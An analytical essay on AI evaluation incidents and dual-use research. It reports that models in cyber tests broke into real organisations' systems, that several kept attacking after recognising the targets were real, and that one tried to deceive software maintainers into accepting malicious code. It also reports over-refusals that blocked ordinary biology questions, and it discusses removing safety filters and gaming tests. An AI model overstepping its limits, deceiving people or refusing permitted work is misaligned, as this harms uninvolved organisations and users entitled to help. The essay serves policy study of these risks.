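### One testing company and several developers

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched for similar cases in its own records, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

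The tests were supposed to involve only fictional companies in closed environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Claude accessed a real company's database containing several hundred rows of data. In another case, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and gave Claude a security company's credentials.

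Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, since Claude had been told that everything it encountered was simulated. That explains why the attacks started better than why they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This may mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents can't establish that.

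Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Automated monitoring is difficult too, because ordinary security software flags nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first worrying transcripts. It has since promised to expand continuous monitoring and to check outside testers more rigorously.

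The open connection also affected other developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that, in one scenario, the company's engineers had chosen a fictional company name without realising that it matched a real web address. Some models then attacked the real site. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had done so, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

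Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what the model had done, so outsiders can't judge the harm.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google about it in late July. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google's Gemini AI reportedly hacked 3 companies during security test*. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed such a lapse.

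Google argued that it did not need to announce the break-ins at three companies because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison fails because a company that offers a bounty invites people to test its systems, and these three had not. Google did inform the companies and the federal authorities. According to Anderson Morris in *Google's AI model Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google security executive Heather Adkins said that the company had also worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

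Irregular says all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents happened in a different scenario. Irregular also says it has fixed the problem, expanded human review of what models do in its tests and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about security. But its post gives few details, and one critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

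### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident in late July, but in this case it had deliberately turned on the internet connection. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but a reviewer rejected it. AISI found that some actions had limited effects but found no resulting real-world harm.

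Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates could considerably overstate how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's in one respect. The task was hard, and in some runs mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also points to the open internet connection and the lack of monitoring designed for the test. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

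The institute now intends to require a reason for each decision to allow internet access, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that models can solve each task in the intended way. It says the incident occurred in "a controlled evaluation", which overstates how much control it had. By its own account, several attempts came close to succeeding, and vigilant people outside the institute stopped them.

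Two of the evaluators have found that very hard tasks can push agents towards real targets, but evaluators need harder tasks to tell the strongest models apart. They also want realistic tasks. Irregular reasonably argues that a test without internet access may underestimate the danger, because real attackers use the internet. However, this doesn't justify unrestricted access, and AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

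In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The senator complained that "misconfigurations" are unacceptable when so much is at stake. That seems fair, since the companies whose systems the models attacked had never agreed to take part.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared attackers would use the model to find flaws in important software. It also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure such software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to expand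 access, with less restrictive cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

Both are forms of managed access, and the best argument for them is that they give defenders time. If a strong model can find a flaw, the software's maker should learn of it before a criminal has the same model. A developer can also vet users and record what they do. In its September review of misuse, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models and credited their safeguards. However, attackers had done a great deal of damage with weaker Claude models, according to the same review, which is a reason for doubt.

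The head start may also be short. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and it has since measured a narrower gap. It cautions that the gap doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can get a comparable model from another.

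Vetting customers has weaknesses too. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an organisation's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An approved defender's key to an unrestricted model would be much more useful to them. Limiting who can buy access also doesn't prevent accidents in testing. The July incidents all involved models that developers or evaluators were running themselves, with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

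Programmes for defenders also have to decide who counts as one. A programme that admits only large companies may leave out small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Large software companies can protect a hospital by fixing the programs it uses, but its staff still have to install the updates.

Restricting the strongest models for a few months still seems worthwhile, because even an imperfect delay lets defenders fix some flaws first. But the benefit depends on how quickly people can write and install fixes, and a model may find flaws much faster. Defenders would then have a growing list of unpatched flaws in other people's computers, and they would have to protect it better than the NSA protected its EternalBlue exploit, which leaked in 2017.

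## Whether evaluations share the problem of biodefence research

To learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an AI company may test a version that never refuses. The Pentagon likewise planned to copy the Russian anthrax strain in order to test its vaccine. If evaluations really resemble that work, the evaluators' defensive justification deserves the same scrutiny as the Pentagon's. The argument that they do has four premises:

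1. The same test can serve defence or attack.
2. The test leaves material that would help an attacker.
3. Outsiders cannot fully check what the test is for or how the evaluators handle its results.
4. The people who run the test have reasons to call it defensive.

Very few people seem to have argued directly for or against this comparison. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, see a "ready parallel" between the dangers of AI models and those of dual-use research in biology. But they present evaluations as part of the remedy and do not discuss whether evaluations are themselves dual-use research.

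An online forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, describes a case closer to biodefence research. Its author wanted a way to detect an AI system that was assembling a set of dangerous capabilities. The author thought building parts of that set was obviously gain-of-function research, but asked how else anyone could test the detector.

### One test with two uses

The Frontier Model Forum divides biology tests into those that cover general scientific knowledge and reasoning and those that cover hazardous knowledge about each stage of an attack. A drug company or a weapons programme could use the general tests to choose a model as a research assistant. The hazardous tests have fewer innocent users, but a safety team and a weapons programme would both interpret a high score as a sign that the model could help with an attack.

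That an attacker could use an evaluation to choose a model is a weak objection to evaluations. A weapons programme could also use exam results to recruit chemists, and nobody regards a university chemistry exam as weapons research. An evaluation is worrying only if it gives an attacker more than a way to choose a model.

Hacking tests often share the problem of biodefence research, because a model that passes a realistic one has carried out an attack on a computer. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that evaluators can easily detect a jump in cyber capabilities, but that in biology this would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". The first premise is therefore true in both fields, but more literally in cyber.

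### What the tests leave behind

Records of biology evaluations mostly contain only parts of what an attacker would need to build a bioweapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean testing whether someone could build such a weapon. Researchers often rely instead on substitute tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An attacker who stole the records of such a test would still have to work out how to apply them to something dangerous.

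But evaluators have good reasons to collect more of the fragments. Liu and colleagues recommend testing each step on a path to harm, so that the tests together show whether a model could complete the whole path, and they are developing more tasks for their own benchmark. A collection that covered every step would measure danger much better, but it would also be close to a checklist for an attack, with a grader for each item.

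Cyber evaluations can leave behind a complete attack, but it may soon stop working. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported for Bloomberg that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in widely used technology. Advice on how to rescue a failed virology experiment could still be useful in ten years. A stolen biology transcript may therefore be more dangerous than a stolen cyber attack in the long run, although the cyber attack is more dangerous at first.

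### What outsiders can check

*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 post by an anonymous biologist, complains that outsiders cannot see the data, settings, answers or grading behind Anthropic's biosecurity tests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) likewise published two example tasks and restricted access to the full set of 107, which it described as accepted practice in biosecurity research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's policy did not commit it to publishing evaluation reports when it released a model.

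Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that independent evaluators already face significant limits on access, and expects growing security requirements to make this worse. According to Lawfare, American export law can also require a licence to share certain biological information with a foreign expert, even one who is in San Francisco. The licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests in weeks. A company that uses only American testers to avoid the delay loses expertise and the foreign witnesses who might reassure other governments.

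Critics of Clear Vision had no bomblet of their own to test, but once a company releases an AI model, anyone with access can question it and compare its answers with the company's claims. Outsiders can't do this with an internal version that has no safeguards.

Governments' secret evaluations are closer to the biodefence cases. Pannu and colleagues quote a US memorandum of October 2024 that directed the Defense Department to advance "classified evaluations" of whether AI models could generate or worsen deliberate biological threats. The purpose appeared protective, but a foreign analyst would see a military organisation secretly studying how AI could aid a biological attack. The plans for NBACC were so contentious for the same reason.

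In cyber security, a published fix gives outsiders some evidence that evaluators used a discovery for defence, but it doesn't show how many other discoveries they kept secret. Outsiders have even more difficulty checking how evaluators handle their tests, since in the incidents of 2026 some companies did not know for months that their own models had attacked real targets.

### Reasons to call a test defensive

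An AI company has little to gain from building a biological weapon, so a hidden purpose behind its evaluations would more likely be commercial. Drug companies will pay for a model that is good at biology, and a test of dangerous capabilities also measures some of the skills they want. An AI company could therefore use a test to improve its product while describing the test to the public as a safety measure.

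An AI developer also has a reason to find little danger, because a worrying result may delay a release. A biodefence agency usually has the opposite incentive, since a more frightening threat can justify a larger budget. The anonymous biologist nevertheless thinks Anthropic exaggerates biological danger and so invites harmful regulation. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to make bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. A sceptic could call this a bid for influence, but sincerely worried people would have done the same.

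For cyber evaluations, the fourth premise is strongest when a government runs them. The same government may have an intelligence service that wants to keep useful flaws secret, as the NSA did with the one EternalBlue exploited. A private tester could also sell a flaw instead of reporting it. Neither possibility shows that a particular evaluator is insincere, but an insincere evaluator could also call its work "defensive", so the label is little evidence of sincerity.

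### Measuring an ability that already exists

All four premises are at least partly true, but they omit the best argument for evaluations, that the model usually exists before it is tested. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper in favour of this kind of testing, argues that ordinary AI development tends to produce harmful capabilities along with useful ones, and that developers must be able to identify them. An evaluator who does so is more like a scientist studying an existing pathogen than one creating a new pathogen.

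According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, two RAND scientists demonstrated in December 2025 that models already on sale could help with a difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. Customers had access to that ability before the demonstration. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. The same comparison works for evaluators' records. A transcript that any customer could obtain adds little to those tools, apart from drawing attention to the possibility.

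Elicitation weakens this defence, because evaluators may get more from a model than its customers can. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study in which OpenAI trained participants to draw out GPT-4's abilities and gave the experts among them a research version that did not refuse requests. Ordinary users had neither the training nor that version.

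*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and recommends that evaluators be able to retrain models, either to remove safety filters or to add capabilities with specialised data, including data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing a filter reveals an ability the model already has, but training the model on weapons data can create a new one, and doing so seems to count as a form of gain-of-function research.

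The justification for such retraining is that attackers could do it too, especially with an open-weight model. The strength of this argument depends on the attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with more money and expertise. Evaluators may therefore build something that no amateur could have built and still underestimate what a state could do.

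In practice, many seem to stop well short of this. A comment in the forum discussion *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* complains that retraining models for specific tasks is still not the norm, and points out that the most capable version of a model does not exist on the day of release, because people later build better software around it. An evaluator who builds that version early is anticipating a threat, but this is less speculative than inventing a pathogen an enemy might one day want, because customers start improving a model as soon as they get it.

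### From advice to experiments

Surrogates make evaluations safer but leave room for doubt. If a model helps people grow harmless bacteria, critics can reply that a dangerous pathogen would be much harder to grow. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and opposes requiring assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. *BioTIER* (2026) likewise favours real-world uplift studies as a direct test of the threats of concern.

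This demand for realism pushes evaluators towards the thing they are trying to prevent. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how companies make their tests harder as models pass the old ones. Even if a model helped people in a laboratory, the essay argues, critics could still credibly object to calling it dangerous. Each objection is an argument for a more realistic trial, but nobody should run a trial realistic enough to answer them all.

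Evaluators have already moved partway in this direction, from grading advice to having people and robots carry it out. That introduces the risk of accidents, which GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes as a persistent source of harm in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. Guerra thinks a study showing that AI can help someone build an influenza virus would often be impossible or inadvisable.

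The law may also stop evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers could inadvertently violate national security laws or the weapons conventions by running or publishing studies of how much AI helps with weapons, particularly if they run real-world uplift trials. A trial with harmless materials should be easy to defend under Article I. But researchers who are unsure of the law may avoid the subject, and the report says these constraints leave a gap in the evidence.

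### When a result changes the model

Evaluators can point to a safeguard that followed from their work, which the CIA could not readily do for Clear Vision. In May 2025 Anthropic published trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by 2.53 times. The result was enough to trigger stricter safeguards, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. A developer can add a filter or delay a release much faster than a government can replace a vaccine.

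The safeguards can also block legitimate uses. Anthropic's Fable model hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. The anonymous biologist wrote that if every new model had the restrictions Fable 5 had at release, people could not ask about their own health problems or undergraduate coursework. *Forbidden Science* (2025) grew partly out of frustration with an Anthropic restriction on discussing chemical methods for recycling plastic.

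These complaints are about what companies do with their test results, and better tests might help address them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing dual-use capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research, but also recommends testing models for hazardous capabilities before release. A company that knows which capabilities are dangerous can avoid suppressing the others.

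The biologist would reply that Anthropic's tests may not be good enough for this. The post lists apparent errors in a public Anthropic biology benchmark, including a question that is about a human organ but uses data from mouse genes. That benchmark measures data analysis, not weapons risk, and the biologist admits to not having checked every criticism thoroughly. Still, if a company restricts useful research because of secret tests, scientists can reasonably ask for some evidence that the tests are sound.

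### Tests as training targets

A test can also make a model more capable. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who obtains a test with an automatic grader has much of what this process requires.

Developers already use tests to train models. Mechanize, which sponsored the anonymous biologist's post, advertises for engineers to build "environments and evals" that AI labs use to train coding agents.

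A small question set would probably be of little use to an attacker for training a model, because a model trained on a few hundred answers may memorise them. The grader would be more useful, since it could score answers to new versions of a task. Cyber ranges are better suited to training than question sets, because a trainer can reset the simulated network and let the model attack it thousands of times.

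Honest developers can also misuse a known test by training a model to refuse its questions. The model may then look safe while still answering similar questions. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers can't game them. It also favours tests in which the developer does not know exactly what the evaluator is running and the evaluator has no direct access to the model's inner workings.

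### Scores as signals

Regulators and customers can use published scores to see which models need better safeguards, but an attacker can use them to choose a model. Liu and colleagues publish accuracy and refusal rates for each model they tested, so a reader can look for one that is capable and rarely refuses.

The refusal rates probably save an attacker little work, since he can ask a model a question and see whether it answers. Accuracy is harder for a beginner to judge. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory uplift trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Someone who cannot recognise a wrong answer would benefit from an expert's ranking of the models, so detailed scores may help the least skilled attackers most.

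There is still a good case for publishing scores, because a company whose model does badly on safety may not fix it until customers and officials know. Evaluators could give the developer time to respond before naming the model, as security researchers do with software flaws. This would work less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

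### What evaluators should share

*The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between sharing results and sharing methods. A company or country may benefit from warning its rivals that a new system poses a global risk of misuse, so that they can prepare. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than testing for them, "could be sensitive to share".

If one company finds a much better elicitation method and keeps it secret, other companies may wrongly conclude that their models are safe. Sharing the method with a few trusted evaluators would reduce that danger, but each additional recipient could leak it.

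Pannu and colleagues propose limiting what evaluators test instead. They want to start with capabilities that could help create pandemics or similar outbreaks in animals and plants. They also prefer to test general capabilities rather than a model's knowledge of particular pathogens. Their reason is that lists of pathogens go out of date, but testing general capabilities also gives evaluators less need to name an agent that might interest an attacker.

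*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) supports this priority by separating steps that alarming headlines tend to merge. A model can design a new genetic sequence without producing a working organism, let alone a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) fairly objects that assessments focused on pandemics often overlook chemical weapons and toxins. These don't spread from person to person, but a small group may find them more practical.

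Evaluators generally publish their findings and withhold the details. RAND (2024) said it tried to provide enough information for policy discussion without empowering malicious actors. Liu and colleagues similarly published their results but withheld one prompt. Both approaches leave evaluators to decide for themselves what is too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers developers a common standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations more transparently.

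### Three kinds of test under the break-even rule

The rule for threat assessment, *aD* > *l* + *d*(1 − *D*), also applies to evaluations. Here *a* is the chance of an attack that uses the model if nobody tests it, *D* is the share of the harm that safeguards resulting from testing would prevent, *d* is how much publication raises the chance of an attack, and *l* covers accidents as well as leaks.

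The figures below are invented, and assume that *a* is 1 percent in each case.

| Test | *D* | *l* | *d* | Harm prevented | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public multiple-choice test | 2% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Private test of a model without refusals | 20% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory uplift trial with harmless materials | 2% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

For the public test, most of the harm comes from *d*. The questions are already public, so there is nothing to leak, but the scores might encourage an attacker or help one choose a model. The benefit is also small, because a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether a person could carry out an attack. The test would do more harm than good on these figures if publication made attacks just 3 percent more frequent, raising *a* from 1 to 1.03 percent. The actual increase may be far smaller, because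 the heads of the leading AI companies already warn publicly about what their models can do.

The main danger of the private test is *l*. A stolen model without refusals would be dangerous however good the public version's safeguards were. If one theft in twenty led to an attack, the chance of theft would have to stay below 4 percent for the test to be worthwhile. But only the risk that the test adds should count. Many biology evaluations happen after a model's main training and before developers add safeguards, so an unsafe version would often exist even without the test. A version that evaluators make specially, or train on weapons data, adds more risk.

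The equivalent cyber test has another source of *l*, since the model itself may escape and attack someone. The 2026 incidents suggest that evaluators should worry about this at least as much as about theft.

In the laboratory trial, *D* matters most. Harmless materials keep the risk of an accident low, but the trial is slow, and its result may arrive after developers have replaced the models it tested. If the delay reduces *D* from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the trial prevents 0.005 percent and adds about 0.01 percent, so it is no longer worthwhile. With a dangerous pathogen, *l* could easily matter most instead.

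*D* can be negative. If a company mistook an inconclusive trial for proof of safety and removed its safeguards, the trial would make an attack more harmful, and laboratory security would not prevent this. But a reliable finding that a model gives little help could justify removing restrictions on scientists, a benefit the rule does not count.

### The cost of not testing

A new pathogen may never exist if a laboratory decides not to make it, but a company may release a model even if an evaluator decides not to test it, and users will then discover what it can do. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that people discovered, only after its release, would consistently give bomb-making instructions when users phrased the request in an unusual way.

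If the example above were repeated 10,000 times, cancelling the private test each time would avoid leaks equivalent to 10 attacks but give up safeguards that would have prevented harm equivalent to 20 attacks. A company could avoid both harms by not releasing the model, but then it would lose the model's benefits without knowing whether the caution was necessary. It could also release the model with very broad restrictions, which would mostly burden scientists asking harmless questions.

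David Relman told The Irish Times that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. This uncertainty is a good reason to test abilities that a model already has, since users will get those abilities whether or not anyone measures them. It is a much weaker reason to train a model on weapons data, because the more dangerous model may never exist if evaluators don't train it.

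## Ways to make a defensive claim checkable

A claim that research is defensive can fail because the stated purpose is false, the product leaks, or the work adds more risk than it removes. Outsiders rarely have the figures to apply the break-even rule, but they can often check simpler things, such as whether anyone outside the project reviewed the work or whether it produced a countermeasure.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | What an outsider could check |
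|---|---|---|
| Review before work starts | Poor balance of benefit and risk | Who the reviewers were, and whether they could stop the project |
| A named countermeasure or decision | False purpose, poor balance | Whether the countermeasure or decision followed |
| Surrogates | Leaked product | Which materials the laboratory held |
| Limits on scale | False purpose, leaked product | Quantities, equipment and stored records |
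| Managed access to results | Leaked product | How many people applied, and how many the gatekeeper refused |
| Independent evaluators | Poor balance, false purpose | Who paid them and what they could see |
| Declarations to other states | False purpose | Whether suppliers' records and intelligence agree with them |
| Reporting of incidents | Leaked product, poor balance | How long the organisation took to report |

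### Before and during the work

Review is easiest before a project starts, when there is nothing to leak and nobody has years of effort to defend. Reviewers can ask whether researchers could answer the same question with an existing sample or a computer model. The legal review of Clear Vision came after the project had begun, and officials were still arguing about the treaty after the tests.

Reviews can fail because the reviewers work for the agency that wants the result. Even an independent committee might not have foreseen that the Australian scientists' mouse virus would overcome vaccination, since the scientists didn't expect it themselves. Reviewers therefore need to reassess a project when it produces an unexpected result.

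A team can also write down in advance which vaccine, software fix or release decision its result will affect, and what action each possible result would lead to. This seems the most useful of the eight safeguards, because outsiders can later check the benefit without seeing the dangerous details. It would have worked only partly for the Jefferson anthrax experiment. If the Pentagon had promised to replace a failed vaccine, an enemy who saw the replacement would have learned that the old one didn't work.

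The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* similarly recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, first decide which outcomes matter most, then identify which capabilities could lead to them, and only then design tests. This should also reduce the number of tests, which matters because even an unnecessary test leaves transcripts behind.

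Naming a decision does little to make a defensive claim checkable if the promise is as vague as "better preparedness", or if the rule makes a reassuring answer likely, as Gupta and colleagues' rule did by using the lower of two expert estimates. A weapons programme could also name a real vaccine, since it would want to protect its own troops.

Surrogates reduce the harm from a theft or an accident, but people still learn skills and methods by working with them, as Bacchus showed. Critics can also always object that the real agent would have behaved differently.

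Limits on scale also make it harder to pursue an offensive purpose under a defensive claim, because a gram of bacteria is of little use for building an arsenal. Evaluators could apply the same idea to AI models by stopping a test once the result is clear. If ten dangerous answers are enough to justify a new safeguard, there is no reason to collect and store a thousand. However, a single good answer may be enough for an attacker, and even a fairly large test may be inconclusive, as the laboratory trial of novices showed.

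### Once there are results

Managed access lets other specialists check a result without releasing it to everyone, but an approved user may lie about their purpose, pass the material on or lose it to a hacker. Independent evaluators can catch a badly designed test or a self-serving interpretation of its results, but they can only examine what the organisation shows them. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it limited them to one week of events.

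Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states' declarations about their biodefence work are often missing or incomplete. Even a false declaration can be useful, because it gives other states something specific to disprove. UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme partly by comparing Iraq's account of its bacterial nutrients with suppliers' records.

Incident reports can prevent later accidents, though not the first one. They also provide some evidence about how often things go wrong, which is needed to apply the break-even rule. But they depend on organisations noticing incidents and choosing to report them. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's three break-ins until a newspaper asked. If reporting is voluntary, companies that report honestly may look more dangerous than those that stay quiet, so a fixed reporting deadline for everyone would be fairer.

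RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. Hindustan Times lists the layers RAND recommends, which include restricting access and detecting misuse. The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three layers independently stopped 80 percent of attempts, only 0.8 percent would get past all three. But an attacker who stole a vetted scientist's account would pass the identity check and probably face weaker filters, so one theft would compromise both layers.

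### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for parts of dangerous toxins or pathogens. Most of this software looks for similarity to known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wondered whether AI design tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software would miss it. The new protein would have a different sequence but the same structure, and perhaps the same effect. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they also asked whether they could work quietly with the people responsible for the software to fix it.

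Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one toxin on a computer, and most looked able to get past screening. Accounts of the first test differ. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes working with two DNA suppliers, while The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that they sent sequences to four companies and that virtually all of the potentially harmful ones passed.

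Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so nobody knew whether any of them would work. The study found a gap in the software but did not demonstrate a way to obtain a weapon.

The researchers had prepared the work for a workshop in October 2023. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up their paper there and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech. They decided to treat the gap like a zero-day in software, keeping it confidential until those who could fix it had done so. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts how they worked confidentially for ten months with screening companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They developed patches and distributed them to DNA suppliers around the world. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

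The *Science* paper reported that the patched tools still missed about 3 percent, on average, of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function. Much of the same team then tried a harder test, in which a buyer orders short pieces of a redesigned sequence. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that two of four patched tools reliably recognised even short pieces without further changes, and that upgraded versions of the other two performed better than before.

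A separate laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as surrogates, suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched software. Wittmann and colleagues concede, however, that the software will stop working if future design tools can make functional proteins with almost no resemblance to known ones. Some researchers have begun developing software to predict what a sequence does, but none of it is ready for use.

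A larger gap may be the suppliers that don't screen orders at all, where a patch can't help. Hindustan Times reports that leading AI companies and scientists have urged the US Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, which it has not yet done.

### Why this claim was easier to check

The best evidence that Microsoft's purpose was defensive is that it took the gap it found in toxin screening to the companies that could close it. Someone who wanted to get toxins past the screening would have kept the gap secret. Closing it also made the discovery mostly useless to an attacker. The CIA did nothing comparable after Clear Vision, and perhaps couldn't have, because no patch can protect against a bomblet.

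It also helped that the design tools were already public, so the researchers were studying a danger that existed regardless of their work. They worked on a computer, so there was no dangerous agent to steal. They published the result under their own names in a peer-reviewed journal, and a later study retested the repaired software.

During the ten months of repairs, though, outsiders could check no more than they could about the Pentagon's anthrax plans. The team also had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies and helped lead the repair, reasoned with his colleagues that anyone with the tools and skills to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already close enough to be told. This makes sense for the method, which such a person could work out alone. But being able to repeat the experiment doesn't make someone trustworthy, and even a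 skilled person may not have thought of trying it.

The study's independence was also limited because its 12 contributors, though drawn from several organisations, included employees of firms that make or use screening software. Those firms had to take part, because nobody else could repair their products, but they also had an interest in reporting that the repairs worked. Microsoft's statement that suppliers widely adopted the patches is similarly hard to verify from outside.

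### Managed access in practice

Publishing the full data would have helped other scientists check the study, but it could also have helped people evade screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

The compromise was to publish the paper and give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those approved sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. Microsoft also planned for IBBIS to release material once the danger has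 passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep this going, which is better than an annual grant that a displeased donor could withdraw. But Tessa Alexanian, an IBBIS employee, co-wrote both papers, so the committee may have to consider requests from scientists who want to find fault with a colleague's work. There is no sign that it has treated critics unfairly. The committee could make its fairness easier to check by publishing how many requests it refuses and why, and by letting applicants appeal to someone outside IBBIS.

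Microsoft describes the arrangement as an alternative to secrecy, but it is only partly that, because the information stays secret from anyone the committee turns away. Still, critics can apply for access, which NBACC's critics never could.

Some biosecurity specialists want similar rules for AI models that design proteins or genetic sequences. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). NTI's head of biological policy wrote in February that the framework recommends tiered access (*Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*), but NTI still had to define the risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the idea. Defining the tiers is the harder task, because developers must judge what a model could do before they know who should have it.

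AI companies have started vetting users themselves. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme in May 2026 for developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and for government partners, and Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September. Anthropic had also cut Fable 5's mistaken refusals of biology questions by about 85 percent in August. A more accurate filter helps every honest user, including students and people at small institutions who might never pass vetting. It seems best to improve the filters first and reserve vetting for requests that are really dangerous.

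### When secrecy prevents outside checks

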